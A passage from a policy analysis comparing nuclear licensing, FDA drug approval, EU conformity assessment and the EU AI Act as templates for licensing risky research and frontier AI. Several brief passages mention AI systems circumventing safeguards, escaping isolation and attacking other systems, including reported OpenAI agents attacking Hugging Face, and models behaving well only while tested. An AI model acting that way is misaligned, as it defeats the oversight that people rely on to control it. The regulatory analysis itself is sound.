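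An operating licence initially lasts up to 40 years, and a renewal currently extends it by up to 20 more. In its July 2026 proposals, the NRC said Congress chose the 40-year limit for antitrust and financial reasons unrelated to safety.

The company's duties continue after the reactor shuts down. It has to set aside money for decommissioning while the plant is earning, then remove the fuel, clean up the site and prove that the remaining radioactivity is below a legal limit. It normally has 60 years to finish, and the NRC ends the licence only after it does. It would make sense for a laboratory's duties to continue in the same way if it stops an experiment but keeps the organism in a freezer.

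### Lighter rules for research reactors

The Atomic Energy Act puts commercial power plants and research reactors in different classes. It directs the NRC to regulate research reactors no more than public safety requires, so universities can run them on campus without resident inspectors or large evacuation zones.

This difference reflects the physics of an accident. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first about 7% of normal output. A large power reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat then has to get rid of

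3,000 × 0.07 = 210 megawatts

or its fuel will melt. A 1-megawatt research reactor has to get rid of only 70 kilowatts, which the surrounding pool of water can usually absorb. It also contains far less radioactive material. Thermal power is therefore a much better basis for a risk class than training compute, because engineers know how it relates to the worst accident.

In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed extending lighter treatment to small commercial reactors through Part 57, a streamlined route for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. Under the July proposals, reactors whose accidents would do less harm could also have a less prescriptive site review.

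### The British site licence and its safety case

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses a company to operate on a particular site. Every licence carries the same 36 standard conditions, on matters such as staff training, modifications, emergency plans and decommissioning. Most require the company to make adequate arrangements and leave it to work out what those should be. Even with a licence, a company building a reactor needs permission to pass each hold point that ONR sets, such as the start of construction or the loading of fuel.

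At each hold point, the company presents a safety case, in which it identifies what could go wrong, explains which barriers would prevent or limit each accident, and gives evidence that the barriers work. The company also has to argue that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, this means taking every further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company must keep the safety case up to date and review it fully about every ten years.

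American regulations prescribe more of a reactor's design than British ones do. This helps companies know what to build, but rules written for one type of reactor may not fit another. The British system adapts more easily to new designs because the company proposes its own precautions, but it depends more on the quality of the company's argument and on the officials who read it.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, even though contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. The official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A second team assigned to argue that the aircraft was dangerous, like the one Calogero proposed for colliders, might have found the hazard.

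### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

In the 1950s and 1960s, regulators had no method for calculating how likely a meltdown was. The AEC instead assumed that a severe accident would happen and required enough barriers and distance to protect the public from it, as NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. A government study of October 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for the common type of American reactor. In PRA, analysts list the events that could start an accident, use a diagram called an event tree to trace each one through the systems that should stop it, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

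Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years. Diesel generators should then start, but they fail 1 time in 100. A steam-powered backup pump should then cool the reactor core until power returns. It fails 1 time in 50, and when it does, the core melts. A containment building should hold in the radioactive material, but it fails in 1 meltdown in 10.

| What happens after the power loss | Calculation | Frequency per year |
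|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | About 1 in 20 |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.98 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.9 | About 1 in 110,000 |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 1 in 1 million |

The frequencies in the last two rows add up to one meltdown in 100,000 years. A real assessment combines a very large number of such paths, which start with events such as burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and operator mistakes.

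The multiplication works only if each probability accounts for whatever caused the earlier failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the diesel generators. If a flood disabled the power lines, generators and pump in the example together once in 10,000 years, it would add ten times as much meltdown risk as all the paths in the table combined.

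In 1987 the NRC's expert committee listed the other weaknesses of these calculations: variable data, doubts about whether the data apply, imperfect understanding of the physics, and inevitable gaps in the analysis. It still thought officials would make more consistent decisions with the calculations than without them.

Operating experience provides a rough check on risk assessments. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the NRC's objective. Designs and regulators differ too much for this rate to refute the assessment of any particular plant, but it is a reason to distrust very low risk estimates. Technologies without a long operating record cannot be checked this way.

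### How safe is safe enough

Congress required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to the public but did not define the phrase. After Three Mile Island, the NRC decided to set numerical goals, and adopted two in 1986 that still apply:

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
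- For the nearby population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The NRC generally translates these into 5 in 10 million per year within a mile of the plant and 2 in a million per year within ten miles (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026, *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*). Because deaths are hard to model, officials mostly use simpler objectives for core damage and large early releases of radioactive material.

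| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year | Death of a person off-site, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (early releases) | 5 in 10 million (prompt), 2 in a million (cancer) |
| South Korea, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 5 in 10 million (early), 1 in a million (later) |
| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | No figure |
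| Netherlands, new plants | 1 in a million | Practically eliminated | 1 in a million |
| United Kingdom | No figure | No figure | 1 in 10,000 (basic level), 1 in a million (objective) |

Some of these numerical criteria are legal limits and others are only objectives. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden have not set any. In the United States, the policy does not allow officials to base a licensing decision on the goals alone, and the NRC concluded that the uncertainties were too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. Applicants therefore have to satisfy detailed engineering rules, and the goals mainly help officials judge whether those rules are strict enough.

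Britain uses two risk figures, a basic level and a lower objective. New facilities should at least meet the basic level, and ONR generally stops pressing for improvements once the risk is below the objective. If the risk is between the two, the company has to argue that further precautions are not worth their cost. A licensing law for other technologies could copy this, since a range leaves room for argument, while a single limit makes the decision depend on one disputed number.

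None of these goals extends naturally to extinction. The Dutch limit comes closest to trying, because it becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills *n* people may happen no more often than 10^-3 / *n*² per year, so the limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10 million. For the whole human population it would be

10^-3 / (8 × 10^9)² ≈ 1.6 × 10^-23

The regulator never intended the formula for this use, and no safety argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Ordinary nuclear safety goals would also be far too lax. With about 440 power reactors in the world, a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year means an accident somewhere every 23 years on average. Society can survive these accidents, so regulators can tolerate them and learn from each one.

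### What licensing costs, and who is to blame

The NRC bills applicants by the hour, at a little over $300 in recent years. A review that took 100,000 staff hours would cost about $30 million. Delay can cost much more. If a company has borrowed $10 billion at 7% to build a plant, it owes $700 million in interest for each year the finished plant stands idle.

Critics of the NRC often cite NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors. The NRC began reviewing its 50-megawatt design in March 2017, finished the technical review in August 2020 and issued the certification in early 2023. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. But much of that went into design and testing that a careful company would have done anyway, so it is unclear how much regulation added. The first customers, a group of utilities based in Utah, cancelled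 their project in November 2023 after the expected price of its electricity rose by about half. The NRC approved a larger version of the reactor in May 2025 after a review of less than two years by staff who already knew the basic design.

Construction costs are harder to explain. The two reactors built under combined licences, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The licensing review took about four years and construction more than ten. In its July 2026 proposals, the NRC conceded that some of the design changes it had to approve during construction "may not have been important to safety". However, the builders had also started work before the detailed design was complete, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017.

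In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues used five decades of US data to try to separate the causes of rising reactor costs. They found that factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. The NRC's critics can reply that some of the supervision exists because regulators demand inspections and records, so the study may understate regulators' influence.

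South Korea complicates the critics' case because it has built reactors far more cheaply than the United States while setting a core damage objective for new plants that is ten times stricter. But a numerical objective doesn't measure the burden of paperwork or of rule changes during a project, and these could be where American regulation adds the most cost. The lesson for other technologies is to settle requirements before the expensive work starts and reopen them only for a serious danger.

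### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 executive order

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The Act cut hourly fees for applicants with advanced designs by about half, gave the NRC new powers to hire and pay staff, and required it to rewrite its mission statement. In January 2025, the NRC revised the statement to include its role in enabling nuclear technology, alongside safety and security.

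President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further. It set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by 23 November 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to finish the rules on time. By September, however, the NRC planned to publish several of the most important rules only in early 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

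| Change | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Final, spring 2026 | Optional licensing route for any type of reactor, built around risk assessment |
| Mandatory hearings | In force since 15 May 2026 | More flexibility in how the NRC holds them |
| Government test data | Final, October 2026 | Applicants can use results from demonstration reactors of the energy and war departments |
| Contested hearings | Final, October 2026 | Most finish in about a year, the simplest in about six months |
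| Advisory committee | Announced November 2026 | Outside experts concentrate on new and safety-significant issues |
| Part 57 | Proposed, due January 2027 | Streamlined route for microreactors |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, due February 2027 | Fixed dose thresholds replace the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" |
| Licensing and siting | Proposed, due February 2027 | Renewals of up to 40 years, more changes without approval, two classes of site review |

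Some of these changes save time without lowering safety standards. Contested hearings used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as practicable after the agency admits a dispute, so the hearing and the review can run at the same time (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Part 53 is optional, and NRC officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

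Other changes alter what counts as safe. NRC's *Part 53* drops the single-failure criterion, a traditional rule that a safety system must still work if any one component fails, and relies on a broader assessment of risk. It also allows reactors in densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society supports it. This may be reasonable for a small reactor with little fuel, but the decision then depends more on risk calculations that the NRC once considered too uncertain to use as licensing standards.

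Faster licensing also needs reviewers. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. By July 2026, the NRC had not used the ADVANCE Act's powers to hire people directly or pay them more flexibly, and had awarded only $335,000 in bonuses, to 18 employees. Still, the NRC (2026) reports that it issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and completed its fastest licence renewal, in under 12 months.

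As with the Select Agent Program, a clean record would not show that the new rules are safe. Suppose they raised the frequency of core damage tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With about 95 reactors, the chance of even one such accident in the next ten years would be

1 − e^(−95 × 10^-4 × 10) ≈ 9%

In an 18 September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the NRC to justify each change and questioned whether it had studied the combined effect of the changes on safety. An agency that loosens many rules at once should have that analysis ready before it starts.

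The reforms also reopen the question that Congress tried to settle in 1974. The executive order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Another order, issued in February 2025, requires the NRC to submit its rules for White House review. Independent agencies had historically been exempt from this review, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026). In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that a year later the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that growing demand for power requires regulators to act more quickly.

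The NRC still differs from the AEC. It does not build reactors, and the rule on government test data still requires applicants to show how their plant differs from the demonstration reactor. But an agency can take on a promotional role without owning anything if its mission, its deadlines and the president who appoints its members all favour approval. A statute for another technology could reduce this pressure by making safety the regulator's only purpose and assigning promotion to a different department.

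### How far the nuclear model fits other technologies

Nuclear regulators know how reactors fail, and the amount of radioactive material in the core sets an upper limit on the harm. A regulator of AI would lack these advantages. Nobody can draw an event tree for an AI model as they can for a reactor, because the model's developers cannot list the parts whose failure would make it dangerous. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is also risky, because it assumes that they fail independently. A capable AI system may look for ways around them and can defeat several together, as a flood can. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had got past their supposed isolation from one another.

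Reactors are easy to count, and they cannot be copied as software can. They need nuclear fuel, which governments can track through a small number of suppliers and with the help of international inspectors. Training frontier AI models requires data centres that are almost as conspicuous as reactors, but a thief can copy a finished model onto ordinary storage, and the compute needed to train another model with the same capabilities keeps falling.

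AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. In January 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write what became Part 53, and the NRC finished in March 2026, nearly two years before its deadline. Reactor designs barely changed in that time, while AI went from models that could write a passable paragraph to agents that do days of skilled work. An AI rule that took seven years to write would be out of date by the time it was finished.

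Defenders of the analogy can reasonably reply that nuclear licensing began without these advantages. The AEC licensed power reactors for years with hardly any operating experience and before anyone could calculate the probability of a meltdown. In a 1956 letter to Congress, it said its approach was based on recognising the possible accidents, making them unlikely, and protecting the public through containment and isolation if one happened anyway. On this view, a new regulator should adopt the same procedure and quantify the risks later. Under that procedure, the applicant bears the burden of proof and needs permission at each stage, inspectors are stationed on site, and the regulator is kept separate from those promoting the technology. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an agency could feasibly put inspectors in all of them.

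This reply is convincing for work that stays in one place, such as a large training run or an experiment in a high-containment laboratory. It is much weaker for releasing a model's weights or publishing a method for making a pathogen, since no containment building can hold something that anyone can copy. When the early AEC's calculations were poor, it could still fall back on having the reactor built far from people. Distance would not give the same protection against a pandemic virus or an AI system connected to the internet, so their regulators would have to be more willing than the AEC was to refuse permission.

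## Product-safety law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines each new drug and may refuse it. US law puts this decision before the first sale because a company makes millions of doses once sales begin. European law is less strict for most other products, from toys to lifts. The maker checks its own product, declares that it meets the law and starts selling, and only some products need an outside check. Both systems apply before sale, but only the US drug system is licensing, because the European rules for these other products don't require an agency's approval.

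### Drug approval in the United States

Congress built the American system in response to disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts how in 1937 the S.E. Massengill company tested a liquid strep throat medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then introduced notification with a waiting period. Companies had to send the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days.

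The sedative thalidomide exposed the weaknesses of that law. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. But the law put few limits on trials, and the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. Seventeen American children were born with defects, some after their mothers took these samples. In 1962 Congress stopped treating the FDA's silence as approval, required proof that a drug works, and gave the agency control over trials.

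A company files an investigational new drug application before it gives a new drug to anyone. The application contains animal test results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The company may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold, and an ethics committee must also approve the trial. Phase 1 usually tests safety in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 often involves thousands. The company then applies for approval, and the FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review.

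The FDA can also require further studies after approval, but it has less leverage by then. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A licensing agency should therefore get essential evidence before it grants a licence.

### Medical device classes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes.

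| Class | Examples | What the maker must do before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages, tongue depressors | Follow general rules, usually without submitting anything for review |
| II | Powered wheelchairs, infusion pumps | Usually show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
| III | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | Usually get approval, with evidence from clinical trials |

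A device that resembles nothing on the market starts in class III and stays there unless the maker persuades the FDA to move it to a lower class. Australia's gene technology law has a similar default for unfamiliar projects.

The equivalence test for class II saves makers from repeating old trials, but small differences can add up over successive versions. In 2005 the FDA cleared an artificial hip from DePuy without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier hips. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide and British records showed that roughly one in eight needed replacing within five years. A law that gives easier treatment to projects resembling licensed ones should compare each new project with the one the agency originally examined, not with the latest variation.

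### Conformity assessment in Europe

Under EU product law, a maker usually follows harmonised standards, which are technical rules from the European standards organisations. The law presumes that a product built to these standards meets the corresponding legal requirements. The maker keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. For riskier products, a notified body must check the product first. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a government has authorised to do these checks. Public authorities inspect goods already on sale and can order their withdrawal.

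A notified body depends on the maker for its information and its fees. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with silicone not meant for medical use, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before the authorities stopped sales in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified the company's quality system, announced its visits in advance, so the company could hide the silicone. EU law now requires unannounced audits of makers of the riskier medical devices.

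### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, builds on this framework. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, apps that make fake nude images of real people without consent | Banned |
| High | Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, human oversight and conformity assessment |
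| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | None |

After a high-risk system passes its conformity assessment, the company registers it where required, signs a declaration of conformity and may start selling it. A substantial change requires a new assessment (Fry, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, 2025). Most companies can assess their own systems. Biometric systems are the only ones on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses that an outside body may assess, though the Commission can extend outside assessment to others (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Implementation*, 2024). AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's own procedure.

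In *Fostering the Common Good* (2022), the lawyer Silja Voeneky and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt criticise the 2021 draft for this, pointing out that it set a lower threshold for high-risk AI than EU law sets for drugs and vaccines. The Commission had argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. That was a fair reason not to require thousands of outside audits at once, but the Commission could still have required a few for the most dangerous systems.

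Self-assessment also depends on standards, which are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied.

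| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
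| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and most of those demands remain. But the amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, and it moved AI in machinery to separate legislation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes.

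The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on the basis of its capabilities, which partly corrects for the weakness of a fixed threshold. Developers of models in this class must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* notes that developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

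The developer does not need approval before release. The Commission can later restrict or recall a model and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also leaves much of the risk assessment to developers. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that this lets developers decide what systemic risk means, and that the Act treats a model as either posing systemic risk or not, with no grades in between. Developers do know their models best, but a company that defines the risk can leave out the parts that would be expensive to fix.

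### Research, internal use and clinical trials

Product law applies when someone sells a product or puts it into use, whereas project licensing applies before dangerous work starts. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts AI made solely for scientific research. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

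Even the newest ban follows this logic. It forbids companies to market AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but the amending regulation states that the ban should not stop them from developing the technical ability to generate images. That approach makes sense when the harm comes from the finished images, but not for a model that could escape or attack other computers during testing, or for a virus that could leak from the laboratory that made it. The duty to notify the Commission gives officials some warning about a large training run, but they cannot refuse permission for it.

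Product-safety law and licensing also differ in purpose. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that risk regulation usually assumes people will use a technology and tries to make it safer. A company filling in a conformity assessment has no reason to ask whether anyone should build the product. Under a licensing law, the agency can ask this before the work starts.

Clinical trials are the main exception, since the law controls them before the company has anything to sell. They show that a product regulator can supervise research when the research itself endangers people. They also show the value of starting with very few people. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an experimental drug that British regulators had cleared for testing. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. All six survived,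 and expert reviewers recommended that future trials of such drugs treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

But these rules mainly protect the people who take the drug. The FDA requires permission for trials, but not for modifying a virus in a laboratory without giving it to anyone. Keeping a trial small also does not contain a danger that can spread, because the first infected volunteer could start an epidemic.

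### The benefits of approval and the cost of delay

The thalidomide case is the best-known argument for approval, but one success cannot show whether the system does more good than harm. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, with no sign that the average new drug had improved. He compared the net loss to patients to a 5–10% tax on their prescriptions. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had looser rules, but less steeply. The law therefore probably caused only part of the decline.

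A 1992 law offers a better test of the effects of delay. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and decisions came faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Because Congress had not lowered the standard of proof, this is evidence for employing enough reviewers but not for lowering that standard.

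The same law set deadlines for decisions. Also in 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA economists disputed the data. If the effect is real, an agency with a strict deadline and too few staff may save time by checking less.

Large trials catch failures that smaller ones miss. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in phase 2 and then failed in phase 3. Fourteen did not work, one was unsafe, and seven were both ineffective and unsafe. The agency chose these examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Some companies might also have run large trials even if they hadn't been required to.

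Medical devices allow a rough comparison between US approval and EU conformity assessment. Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in 2016 that 27% of devices first sold in the EU later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those first sold in the United States. A gap remained after they adjusted for other differences. But manufacturers may take their more experimental devices to Europe first, and European patients also got the useful ones sooner.

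Approval cannot remove rare risks. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients includes no such death is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 74%

The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Drug regulators can accept some failures like this because they can protect later patients by taking a product off the market. An agency that licenses potentially catastrophic research cannot be as tolerant of failure.

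### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for an "FDA for AI"

Many people have proposed regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. Companies test properly because they need approval, and the agency uses the test results to judge the product. Drug companies also have a long-term reason to behave well, since much of their future profit depends on drugs that the FDA has yet to approve. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help this system work.

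| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct thing to regulate | A molecule | A model that developers and customers keep modifying |
| Identifiable companies | The company that applies for approval | A few well-known developers, but many companies that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large groups of patients | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
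| Tests that the regulator can observe | Registered trials, often in hospitals | Tests inside the company, with uneven records |
| Development that is hard to hide | Patients, doctors and insurers deal mainly in recognised products | Large training runs leave traces at data centres, but small ones may not |
| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of companies, and doctors who control prescriptions | Few leading developers, but no comparable profession |

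Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the measurement of risk the greatest obstacles. Researchers often test a model by attacking it to find weaknesses, but they mainly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well only while people are testing it. A drug cannot do this, so adding patients makes a drug trial more reliable, but adding more tests of the same kind may not make the results for an AI model more reliable.

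Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they think governments could learn from reporting duties and other light rules first. They concede that this gradual approach fails if the worst harm comes early. Legislators could therefore require approval for a few extreme projects now, even with imperfect tests, and use lighter rules to gather evidence about the rest. Requiring approval would be harder to defend for ordinary AI products, because a regulator with unreliable tests would delay many safe products to catch very few dangerous ones.

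### Two alternatives to simple approval

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on aircraft certification rather than drug approval. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of compute would first apply for a training authorisation, submitting much the same information as the 2024 draft of the Responsible AI Act would require for a training licence. During monitored training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating where and how people may use it.

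The scheme's main advantage is that it requires authorisation before training, which makes it closer to project licensing than to ordinary product law. Its drafters admit that a company might use a model internally without permission, and that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments for them. A developer that pays for training before the list is final would also press the regulator to keep it short. Setting the most important requirements before training would reduce that pressure.

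Voeneky and Schmidt would instead make companies deposit money in a fund before they sell a high-risk AI product. A commission of independent experts would set the amount and review it regularly. The company would get the money back after perhaps five to ten years if the product had caused no damage. The deposit is meant to make up for the weakness of liability when the damage exceeds what a company owns.

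Suppose that an invented company worth €1 billion can sell one of two products. The safer one would earn €100 million and the riskier one €150 million, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The damage would be €1.2 billion from the safer product and €50 billion from the riskier one. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it loses the same €1 billion and prefers the product that earns more. The public would bear the rest, which comes to an expected loss of

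0.01 × (€1.2 billion − €1 billion) = €2 million

for the safer product and

0.01 × (€50 billion − €1 billion) = €490 million

for the riskier one. If the deposit equals this expected loss, the riskier product ties up €490 million. At 7% interest, that costs the company about €197 million over five years, far more than the extra €50 million it would earn, so it chooses the safer product.

The deposit works well as a deterrent in this example, but it would pay for only about 1% of the €50 billion. It also requires a credible probability estimate. When experts disagree, Voeneky and Schmidt would give more weight to those whose past estimates were more accurate, but nobody has a track record on disasters that have never happened. The deposit would also come due only before sale, after the research is over. The fund could supplement a licence for projects with large but limited risks, but could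 not replace one for projects that might kill everyone.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model with the record of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), noting that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

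The FAA must approve an aircraft design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane might stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing made the software about four times more powerful, and many FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA also let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

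The Boeing employees who checked its planes for the FAA still worked for a company that was racing a competitor. In a 2016 internal survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of them reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a correction. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

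Deception was a cause as well as delegation. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, and a company can also deceive an agency that does all its own checking. The case is better evidence against letting applicants judge the new parts of a project than of a failure of permit procedures in general, which is how Voeneky and Schmidt count it. Most of the MAX's design was familiar because the plane was a version of a 1960s aircraft, and checks by Boeing's staff may have been adequate for the familiar parts. MCAS on the MAX was unfamiliar and could cause a crash, so it needed the closest independent review.

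In 2019 the head of the FAA told the Senate that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress instead tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers face fines for pressuring them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review critical design features itself before delegating them. Employees who report problems also have stronger legal protection.

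It is too early to tell whether these reforms have made new designs safer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The reforms to design approval were not meant to prevent such factory errors. The next month, experts conducting a review required by Congress found that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for reporting problems. The FAA had taken over the final safety check of each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, alternating weeks with the agency. This is a sensible way to restore delegation because the agency can compare Boeing's results with its own.

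### Product, nuclear and project licensing compared

Because it acts earlier than a product regulator, an agency that licenses projects usually has weaker evidence.

| | Product law | Nuclear licensing | Project licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A drug, device or other product | A reactor on a particular site | A planned piece of research or development |
| Timing | Before sale or use, and before human trials of drugs | Before construction and operation, then until the site is clean | Before dangerous work starts, and again at later stages |
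| Burden of proof | On the maker, who must convince an agency or sign a declaration of conformity | On the company that builds or runs the reactor | On the applicant, once there is a credible danger |
| Evidence | Tests of the finished product, or compliance with standards | Engineering analysis, failure rates of parts, operating experience | Theory, forecasts, smaller experiments, tests of containment |
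| Typical failure | Harm before sale, rare side effects, or a check that depends too much on the maker | Several safeguards fail together, or reviews add cost without adding safety | A wrong forecast, or a dangerous project that never applies |

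## Constitutional and administrative limits on licensing research

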